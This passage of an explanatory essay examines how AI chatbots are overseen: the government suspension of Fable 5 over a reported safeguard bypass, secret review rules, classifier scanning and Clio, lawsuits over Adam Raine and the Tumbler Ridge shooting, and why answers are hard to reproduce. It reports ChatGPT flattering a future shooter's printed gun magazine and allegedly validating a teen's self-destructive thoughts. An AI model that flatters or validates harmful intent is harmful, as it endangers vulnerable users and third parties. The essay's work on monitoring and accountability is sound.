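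According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to comply. It understood the concern to be a reported way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the government had seen, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

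The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter. SecurityBrief reports Anthropic's claim that the filter stopped the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. Like a pass on a Chinese test, this figure is limited because it covers a known technique and not undiscovered ones. Anthropic also conceded that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

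The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This secondhand account seems to cover the old safeguards too. If so, it is hard to reconcile with a worldwide shutdown.

### The customer list for GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Sobhan (2026) also mentions the officials' request in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, a DW report drawing on AFP, Reuters and dpa.

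Officials who approve customers don't need to predict a model's answers, because they only need to know who will receive them. This makes some sense for cybersecurity, where the same answer can help a bank repair its software or help a thief break in. It makes very little sense for values, because if GPT-5.6 had tended to praise mass murderers, approving its customers would only have limited who saw the praise.

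The practice continued through the summer. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a government index of 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, that name partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but its article is based on a letter and index that the other side in the lawsuit has posted.

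The White House finished the voluntary framework around 1 August and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but refused to publish it. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson says officials won't "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone. Fortune reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country can't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Chinese users can look up the score a chatbot needed to pass, but American users can't find out whether the framework sets one.

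### Whether users can tell who chose a refusal

When Fable 5 hands a question to Opus 4.8, the user may reasonably want to know who decided that. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* argues that nobody outside the negotiations can tell. The post comes from SpeechMap, a project that measures what AI models will and won't help people write. It is advocacy and ends with a request for donations, and its author drafted it with help from Claude, apparently Fable 5. These are reasons to check the argument, which is fairly easy to do.

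SpeechMap starts from the premise that Anthropic and the government negotiated Fable 5's new refusal boundary in private. Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, which sounds a lot like licensing. The cybersecurity filter was clearly part of the talks, but the biology filter's role is less clear. Officials may never have raised it, they may have been ready to demand one but found Anthropic's good enough, or they may have demanded one and the existing filter already met the demand. The Verge and NBC News found at launch that questions about mRNA vaccines were being sent to the older model. A user would see the same thing in all three cases.

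SpeechMap correctly argues that users can find the limits on the model's answers by asking it thousands of questions, but can't learn from those answers who set the limits. SpeechMap's early tests found changed answers to only a small fraction of prompts, and we can't infer anything from that about what Commerce demanded.

The post goes too far in calling the answer unrecoverable "even in principle". If an official demanded a biology filter, a court or Congress could question both that official and whoever received the demand. No record can prove what officials would have demanded if the filter hadn't existed. But someone contesting a refusal first needs to establish whether officials made a demand at all, which is an ordinary factual question.

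SpeechMap also claims that Anthropic can no longer loosen its cybersecurity filter, but this is a prediction. No published agreement forbids it, and Anthropic says it will keep refining the filter to reduce false alarms. Still, after losing its best public model for nineteen days, Anthropic will probably ask Commerce before loosening anything. The post also complains that the government bypassed its new voluntary review in June. This is a little unfair, because the agencies still had seven weeks left to design the review and Fable 5 was already public.

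The most useful part of the post is its list of remedies. SpeechMap wants every refusal to come with a reason and the name of the model that answered, and companies to publish refusal statistics by topic and model version. It also wants the public to know what officials asked for and under what authority. Anthropic could provide the first two by itself, and has already told users about the order, the new filter and the extra false alarms, but the public still doesn't know what Commerce asked for.

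### The case for review

The government has a serious reason to examine these models before release. Anthropic itself writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A hospital that loses its patients' records to an attacker using such a model never agreed to that risk, and deleting the model's answer afterward won't bring the records back. The developer, meanwhile, has a large financial stake in the launch. Anthropic accepts at least part of this argument. Its statement of 12 June supports a government power to block unsafe deployments if a statute creates that power and the process is transparent and fair.

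The main objection is that delay also harms people. During the suspension, more than a hundred security executives signed an open letter arguing, according to SpeechMap's summary, that Fable 5 had been doing routine defensive work. Flaws it could have found stayed unfixed while it was switched off. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether suspending the model or leaving it available was more dangerous in June.

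Security concerns justify testing a model and keeping a working bypass secret until the developer has fixed it. They are a much weaker reason to hide which subjects officials asked a company to filter. Anyone can find out what the model filters by asking it questions, so publishing the list would help an attacker very little.

Review also depends on a competent and independent reviewer. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

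The administration is also pressing companies to arrange their own checks. Six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary accord, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Their announced controls concern models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could assess those controls well without examining why a model refuses a question about vaccines.

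### The two lawsuits

Legion, a customer, brought the challenge to the Fable 5 suspension. The company makes litigation software in San Jose and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued less than two weeks after the shutdown, called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls. The case leaves open whether export law allows such an order, and the government could issue another. It ended before any court applied *Freedman*'s requirement of a prompt decision.

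The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for records of the voluntary framework. In August, the group asked for the framework, its legal authority and the names of participating companies, then sued four agencies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, supported the group's motion for a preliminary injunction (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, 2026).

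On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny counts 30 withheld records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government's grounds include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, which it says came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may keep the records secret.

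In September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the approved partners, the legal authority and the terms for joining a related government clearinghouse. The request does not cover what Commerce asked Anthropic to filter in June, so even a complete victory would not answer SpeechMap's question about Fable 5.

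## Finding harmful answers in private conversations

Tests before release cover only the questions testers thought to ask, so somebody has to notice the other harmful answers after release. On Facebook, strangers spot many harmful posts for free, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's answers.

### What strangers do for a moderator

If 5,000 people see the photograph of the gunman on Facebook and one in a thousand reports it, Meta receives five reports, perhaps some from people who knew a victim. Another viewer might remember that Meta removed the same caption from a different page a week earlier and ask why this one is still up. A journalist can collect both posts and write about the difference. They can all do this without the uploader's consent or Meta's data.

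Suppose a chatbot tells an admirer of the gunman that the killings were justified. Only he sees the answer, and he likes it. If 5,000 other admirers get a similar answer, each sees only their own conversation, and only the company could find out how many there were. Some answers are public, such as Grok's replies on X and those in screenshots that users post. But people mostly post answers that are funny or outrageous, and an answer that slowly persuades someone may be neither.

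### Asking the user

The simplest substitute is the pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many chatbots show under an answer. A thumbs-down is a decent report because it identifies the answer and the prompt that produced it, and comes from someone who has read both. Users will press it when the model refuses a reasonable request or gets a recipe wrong. They are much less likely to press it when an answer flatters them, repeats a falsehood they believe, or helps them with something they shouldn't be doing.

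In September 2025, a teenager in British Columbia sent ChatGPT a photo of a large-capacity gun magazine she had made on a 3D printer. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that ChatGPT called it "super cute" and returned her smiley face. Five months later she killed eight people. She had no obvious reason to complain about ChatGPT's answer, and if a developer also trains on users' approval, answers like it could become more likely.

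### Scanning for rare conversations

A company can instead run a classifier over its users' conversations without waiting for a complaint. A classifier is a program that estimates whether a text belongs to some category, such as threats of violence, but it has trouble detecting anything rare.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the figure of more than 800 million weekly users in Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). Suppose a hypothetical detector seems accurate, catching 90% of these people (its sensitivity) and correctly clearing 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

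The detector flags 1.08 million of the users at risk. It also flags 1% of the other 798.8 million, which is almost 8 million people. The share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{1.08}{1.08+7.99}\approx 0.12$$

So about seven in eight flagged users showed no such sign. In a footnote, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

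People could check the flags, but there would be about nine million a week. At the thousand decisions a day that Willner described, checking them would take roughly 1,800 reviewers working five days a week. A conversation also takes much longer to read than a photo caption.

Attack planning is presumably far rarer. If one user in ten million is planning a shooting, that is 80 people, and the same detector would flag 72 of them along with eight million false alarms. Even half of its flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one user in eleven million. A real system can improve on this by ranking the flags and sending only the most alarming ones to human reviewers, but it will then miss planners who write calmly.

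The same problem affects the estimate of 0.15%. The hypothetical detector would flag about 1.13% of all users, more than seven times the true share, so anyone estimating that share from flags has to correct for the false ones. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. Some risks appear only across many messages that are each harmless alone. OpenAI calls recognizing these risks a difficult, long-term challenge and is working on it for self-harm and harm to others.

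Someone overseeing the model can't use the 0.15% to judge its answers, because it counts users who wrote something alarming, and many of them may have received good answers. OpenAI says its safeguards and updated model reduced answers that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. It doesn't say how common those answers were in real conversations, so the rate might have fallen from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. Experts also don't always agree on which answers are bad. Clinicians who rated mental health answers for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

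### Grouping conversations with Clio

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns across many conversations without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Suppose 400 people ask Claude about our gunman in one week.

1. A language model reads each conversation and describes it briefly, for example by its topic or the task the user set, leaving out private details. Clio also records simple facts such as the number of turns.
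2. Clio turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts them into groups. Most of the 400 conversations probably end up together.
3. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. For each remaining group, a model looks at a sample and writes a title and summary, such as "Discuss the motives of a mass shooter".
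4. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups from broad categories down to narrow ones. Analysts browse them on a map, which they can color by, for instance, the share of requests that Claude refused.

Clio reconstructed the known topics of 19,476 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, much less than hiring people to read them.

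Clio is good at finding misuse that looks innocent in individual conversations. It uncovered a network of accounts that used Claude to produce keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for résumé help and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, but had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

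Clio would be less helpful with our rule about murderers. Anthropic could learn from it that several hundred people had asked about the gunman, but not whether Claude had praised him, unless an analyst had also requested a description of the answers. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. The minimum group size is meant to hide such cases. In safety investigations, Anthropic drops both the minimum and the final privacy check and lets a few authorized staff trace results to accounts. This makes Clio more useful against abusers but removes much of the privacy that made it attractive.

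Even the ordinary version offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries. Anthropic's own audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. A later paper, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), examines how someone could extract private information from the output of systems like this one. It describes the last check as a model that grades each summary's privacy from 1 to 5, so users are relying on one model to catch another's mistakes.

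Critics of Claude can't run Clio on its conversations. They have to rely on the results Anthropic chooses to publish, which leave out business customers.

### Donated conversations and outside reports

Researchers can also ask users for their conversations. WildChat, a public dataset, comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers collect their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors tried different models.

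Neither group of users is typical. Tamkin and colleagues found that coding was popular in both datasets, as it was among Claude's users. But WildChat contained many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS had more users testing what the models could and would do. A person in a crisis is also unlikely to pick a chatbot that publishes conversations. Donated chats can prove that a model gave real people certain answers, but they are weak evidence of how often it gives them.

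Outsiders can also test a model and report what they find. Software companies have long had procedures for accepting reports of security flaws from strangers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI companies should accept reports about a much wider range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. It also proposes a standard form for reports and a way to pass each one to other developers whose models may share the flaw.

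A good report on our rule would give the prompt, the model version and how often the model praised the gunman, say 14 times out of 50. The developer could repeat the test before and after a fix, which makes the report more useful than a thumbs-down. But a tester has to think of the question first, and very few will spend months pretending to be a lonely teenager.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that they produced his chat logs and accused ChatGPT of validating his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". According to Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims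 sue OpenAI*, they also allege that he had already attempted suicide four times and that ChatGPT knew this. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames, among other things, Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT.

The logs reached the public only because a family sued after losing their son. Nobody outside OpenAI could have compared his conversations with those of other teenagers. But the parents' complaint suggests that better detection might not have been enough. It alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

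The case is ongoing. California Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT product liability cases that a San Francisco judge now handles together. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits in July, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years. In August the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

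### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the second case, OpenAI's software did raise an alarm. The teenager with the printed magazine was Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. In June 2025, the software flagged her account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to lawsuits described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The suits claim that an internal safety team recommended telling the police, and that OpenAI's leaders vetoed this and closed the account instead. OpenAI says the conversations didn't meet its threshold for telling the police, which was an imminent and credible risk.

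Van Rootselaar then used a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the shooting. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and brother at home and six people at the local secondary school, then herself. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the earlier flag 11 days later. OpenAI's Sam Altman apologized in April for not alerting the police.

It is easier to be certain about a flag after a shooting than before it, because presumably many people write violent things to ChatGPT and never hurt anyone. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that, from November, the shooter's use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These are fair points about whether OpenAI could have predicted the attack, but they don't explain why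 someone the company had banned over violent content could return and discuss gun magazines with its chatbot.

Closing the account was like taking down a post. It removed one user for a while but did not change how ChatGPT responds to a photo of a homemade magazine. OpenAI told Canadian officials that it has since improved its detection of repeat violators and its handling of potential threats, which helps more with keeping banned users out than with changing ChatGPT's responses.

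Outsiders then struggled to get the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province sued in California, where a federal court is handling its case along with those of families, survivors and the school district.

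OpenAI wanted to keep the full conversation history under seal. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that most of the conversations must enter the public record. She allowed OpenAI to black out instructions for making explosives and other weapons, and gave the parties a few weeks to propose redactions to the complete logs. The public will be able to study these answers because OpenAI kept the records and the judge ordered their release after eight people died.

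OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, which raises the unsettled question of whether a model's answers are speech. It also argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn others about a dangerous patient, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). The judge scheduled a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's separate request to move the litigation to British Columbia.

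### Whether companies should scan

The privacy objection to scanning is strong. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes they have only imagined, partly because they believe nobody is listening. If they start to expect a visit from the police, some of those who most need help will stop asking for it or switch to a model that nobody monitors. In the example above, false alarms also affect almost eight million people a week. And a government could use the same software to look for dissidents. Tamkin and colleagues accept that users may find even Clio invasive and that others could misuse such a tool to undermine civil liberties.

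However, the children at Tumbler Ridge were not part of the conversation and could not have learned about it. The company's software has to process every message to answer it, so an automated check by itself reveals little to anyone new. The intrusion becomes serious when a person reads the conversation or the company passes it on.

It therefore makes sense to base the response to a flag on how often flags are wrong. If seven out of eight flags are mistaken, offering all eight users a crisis line number wastes a few seconds of seven people's time, but sending police to all eight homes does a lot of damage. Before a company reports a user to the police, a person should read the conversation, and the evidence should be much stronger than a classifier's score. OpenAI's threshold of an imminent and credible risk is defensible for that reason, but "imminent" doesn't fit well with attacks that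 someone may plan for months.

Checking a model's values requires much less personal information. To find out how often ChatGPT compliments people on their weapons, OpenAI could count such answers in a sample without learning who received them. Publishing the count would expose nobody, so privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold it than to withhold transcripts.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is one of the few officials investigating a chatbot's answers. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the investigation covers how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses, including the responses' potential "to influence behaviour". The commissioner's office asked OpenAI for information in February and ordered it to produce records in September. OpenAI is challenging that order in court.

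## Establishing what a model said

A moderator who receives a complaint about a Facebook post can usually open the post, but a chatbot company can see the answer a user complains about only if it has kept the conversation. Anyone outside the company has to rely on the user's copy or ask the chatbot again, and it may give a different answer.

Suppose a user named Dana asks a chatbot about the gunman, gets the reply "he did what had to be done" and sends the company a screenshot. An employee enters the same question, gets a firm condemnation of the killings and tells her that he can't reproduce the problem. Dana may well be telling the truth, even if the employee did nothing wrong.

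### Why the answer changes

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. The probabilities come from a formula called the softmax, in which $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely as it increases. Suppose the answer to Dana's question can only begin with "No", "Many" or "Yes", with scores of 5, 2 and 0.

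| Temperature | "No" | "Many" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 94.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

The weights and the question are the same in every row, but "Yes" comes up about once in 16 answers at a temperature of 2 and once in 22,000 at 0.5. If the employee's test runs at a lower temperature than Dana's app, he will probably never see her answer. Users often can't check or change the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't set it for GPT-5.

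At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely next token, so identical questions should get identical answers. They often don't, because computers round numbers as they add them, which means the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Dana's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

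*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured this effect. The lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once answers differ by one token, everything after it can differ too. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same.

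These rounding effects probably don't explain Dana's screenshot by themselves. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they barely change probabilities close to 0 or 1 but affect those between 0.2 and 0.8 a good deal. So rounding could easily switch a model from one way of condemning the gunman to a similar one, but it is much less likely to turn a nearly certain "No" into a "Yes".

The model may also have changed since Dana asked. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in APIs, the connections through which other companies' software uses a model. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each offering a particular model from a particular provider, and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Those probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers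 counted only jumps far outside an endpoint's normal range. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The method also can't tell whether a change came from retraining the model or from new hardware. But hourly checks would cost only about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so a critic could use the method to show that something changed between a complaint and the company's test. It needs an API that reveals token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers reached on OpenRouter, a large gateway to models, revealed them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*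 (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers.

An unchanged version name is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Żatuchin (2026) points out in *The Dice Roll Method* that a provider can change its safety filters or how it routes requests without announcing a new version. A new system prompt can also change the answers overnight.

If the chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on which pages it finds. Some models, such as Perplexity's Sonar, search by default. If a fan site was the top result when Dana asked and has since gone offline, the employee's search will return something else. Location matters mainly because a search from the gunman's home town may bring up different news from a search abroad.

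The rest of the conversation also matters, because the model generates each answer from all the text before it. If Dana had spent an hour asking the chatbot to play the gunman's defense lawyer, its answer would be much less alarming. The employee wouldn't reproduce that answer by typing in only her last question, and he wouldn't learn why from a screenshot of the last message.

### What the chatbot remembers about the user

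Many chatbots also carry information from one conversation to another. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 questions into their own accounts and report the answers. They also sent the questions to the same models through an API, without any memory of a user. One question asked for five companies, and Tesla appeared in 93% of the lists from the API but only 35% of those from users' accounts.

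Memory may not account for that whole gap, because the app and the API can also differ in their system prompts and settings. A test by Wang and colleagues addresses this. They inserted other people's old chats before 514 exam questions to imitate users with different histories. For GPT-4o mini, 23% of the questions then got at least one answer that had not appeared in ten attempts without a history. Some of those answers would probably have appeared in further attempts anyway, so 23% probably overstates the effect of the history. Both models are now old, and shopping lists and exam questions are quite different topics from murder. But a company that tests only a blank account is clearly not testing what Dana uses.

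Dana may not know this herself. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) studied 20 people developing software with ChatGPT. Fifteen knew that ChatGPT could share information across conversations, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. A user who has never heard of Memory won't think to mention it in a complaint.

This makes it hard to prove what the chatbot said. To reproduce the answer, the employee may need access to Dana's account and everything the chatbot has stored about her. She might reasonably not want him to see that information, and her later conversations may have changed it by the time he looks.

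### How many times to ask again

Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability $p$ each time someone asks. The chance of missing it once is $1-p$, and the chance of missing it in all of $n$ separate attempts is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once, we need to get the chance of missing it every time down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

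Rounding up, this gives:

| Probability of the answer | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For rare answers, $n$ is roughly $3/p$. Even an answer with a probability of 1% will reach about a thousand people if 100,000 ask about the gunman in a week. At one minute per attempt, Dana would need five hours to make 299 attempts by hand. The company could make them with a short script, so it makes sense to expect the company to do it.

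A few failed attempts to reproduce an answer prove very little. Say Dana's answer has a probability of 1% and the employee asks 20 times. Even if Dana is honest, the chance that he never sees it is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. If he first thought it equally likely that she was honest or had faked the screenshot, he should now put the chance of a fake at $1/(1+0.82)$, or 55%. After 299 misses, he should put it at 95%. But if the answer's probability is one in 10,000, he should put the chance of a fake at only about 51%, even after 299 misses.

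The formula also assumes that each attempt has the same probability of producing the answer as Dana's question did. The employee can meet part of this condition by starting a new conversation each time, because otherwise the earlier answers become part of the prompt. He can't meet it if he uses a different version of the model, a blank account or different wording, and then even thousands of failed attempts are almost no evidence about what happened to Dana.

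Żatuchin, whose company sells this kind of repeated testing, warns against treating repeats as fully independent, because they share a prompt, a model and a moment in time. His own work shows why it is important to keep records. He withdrew the fixed numbers of runs he first recommended because they were based on output from a synthetic data generator that had replaced the real study files. He now recommends a small pilot to measure how much the answers vary. He has studied only brand recommendations, but the advice seems sensible for other subjects.

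Even if Dana's screenshot is genuine, it doesn't show how often the chatbot gives this answer. If ten million people ask about the gunman and one answer in a million praises him, ten genuine screenshots of praise could appear online and look like a pattern. Screenshots are also easy to edit, and they leave out whatever was above the top of the screen.

Some complaints can rest on a single answer. If a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant is a convicted murderer, that answer alone may cause all the harm. The applicant then has to prove what the chatbot said, and new answers to the same question are a poor substitute for a copy of the original.

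### What to keep

A record is useful if someone who doesn't trust the person complaining can check it and set up the same test.

| What the record contains | Why it matters | Can the user supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation, including uploaded files | Earlier messages may have asked for the answer | Usually |
| The exact model version | Another version may behave differently | Often only the product's name |
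| The system prompt | It may have caused the answer | Only if the operator publishes it |
| Settings, such as temperature and filters | They change how likely the answer is | Rarely, in a consumer app |
| The memory state: what the chatbot had stored about the user | It may have changed the answer | In part, if the app displays it |
| Copies of the web pages the chatbot retrieved | The pages may change or disappear | Only if the user saved them in time |
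| The date, time and time zone | They let the company find its own logs | Yes |

*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) is a decent template for the technical part of the record. For each of five providers, it lists the model version requested, the version named in the replies, the server's address and the settings sent. All the calls took place within three minutes on the morning of 1 September 2026, each in a new conversation. Where a provider doesn't disclose its default settings, the paper lists them as unknown, so anyone who later gets different results can see that a hidden setting might be the reason.

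Dana can't produce most of this, but the company can. The simplest solution would be for the company to ask users who report an answer for permission to save the whole record, and to give them a copy. This would hardly affect anyone else's privacy. It would also protect the company, which could show that Dana had asked for a defense lawyer's speech or that the screenshot didn't match the stored text.

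A company could also make its answers repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets each request carry a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so the same request gets the same answer even at temperatures above 0. The average slowdown was about 34%, which is a lot to impose on every request for the sake of a few complaints. Replaying an answer also requires the original weights, which the company may have retired. Storing the text is much cheaper and settles most disputes about what the chatbot said.

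### The New York Times and OpenAI's logs

Proving a pattern intrudes more on privacy because it requires the conversations of people who never complained. The biggest dispute over such records is in a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of its articles to build AI systems. Other news organizations have joined the suit, and the plaintiffs want ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their work.

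On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT's output. *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (Willison, 2025) explains that the order covered even temporary private chats and the answers that paying customers received through the API. OpenAI normally deletes such content after 30 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the order an "overreach". The judge wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. This was reasonable to suspect, since someone who uses a chatbot to get around a paywall has a motive to delete the chat. But the order also preserved the deleted conversations of many people who had never asked for a news article.

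OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the news outlets. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the output of accounts the Times had flagged.

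The two sides also fought over how many conversations the newspapers' lawyers could see. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, recounts that the news organizations asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search those 20 million by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang refused, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order to produce the entire sample.

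Wang reasoned that conversations without copied articles are still relevant because they help show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals. Anyone investigating a model's values also needs the unremarkable conversations. If a search turned up 2,000 answers praising murderers, we would still need to know whether users had asked about murderers 4,000 times or four million times. A large sample also helps catch rare behavior. By the formula above, about three million conversations give a 95% chance of catching something that happens in one out of a million, and a sample of 20 million should contain about 20 cases.

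Stein accepted that users have "sincere" privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order covered the material. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. That distinction is the least convincing part of his reasoning, because those users didn't expect a newspaper's lawyers to read their conversations. Removing names also won't always hide someone who has described their job, children and small town.

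A stronger defense of the ruling is that the sample left out the most sensitive material. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes deleted chats, temporary chats and ChatGPT Enterprise conversations. Leaving these out respects the users who most clearly wanted their conversations gone, but it makes the sample less accurate, because praise of mass murderers is probably more common in deleted and temporary chats.

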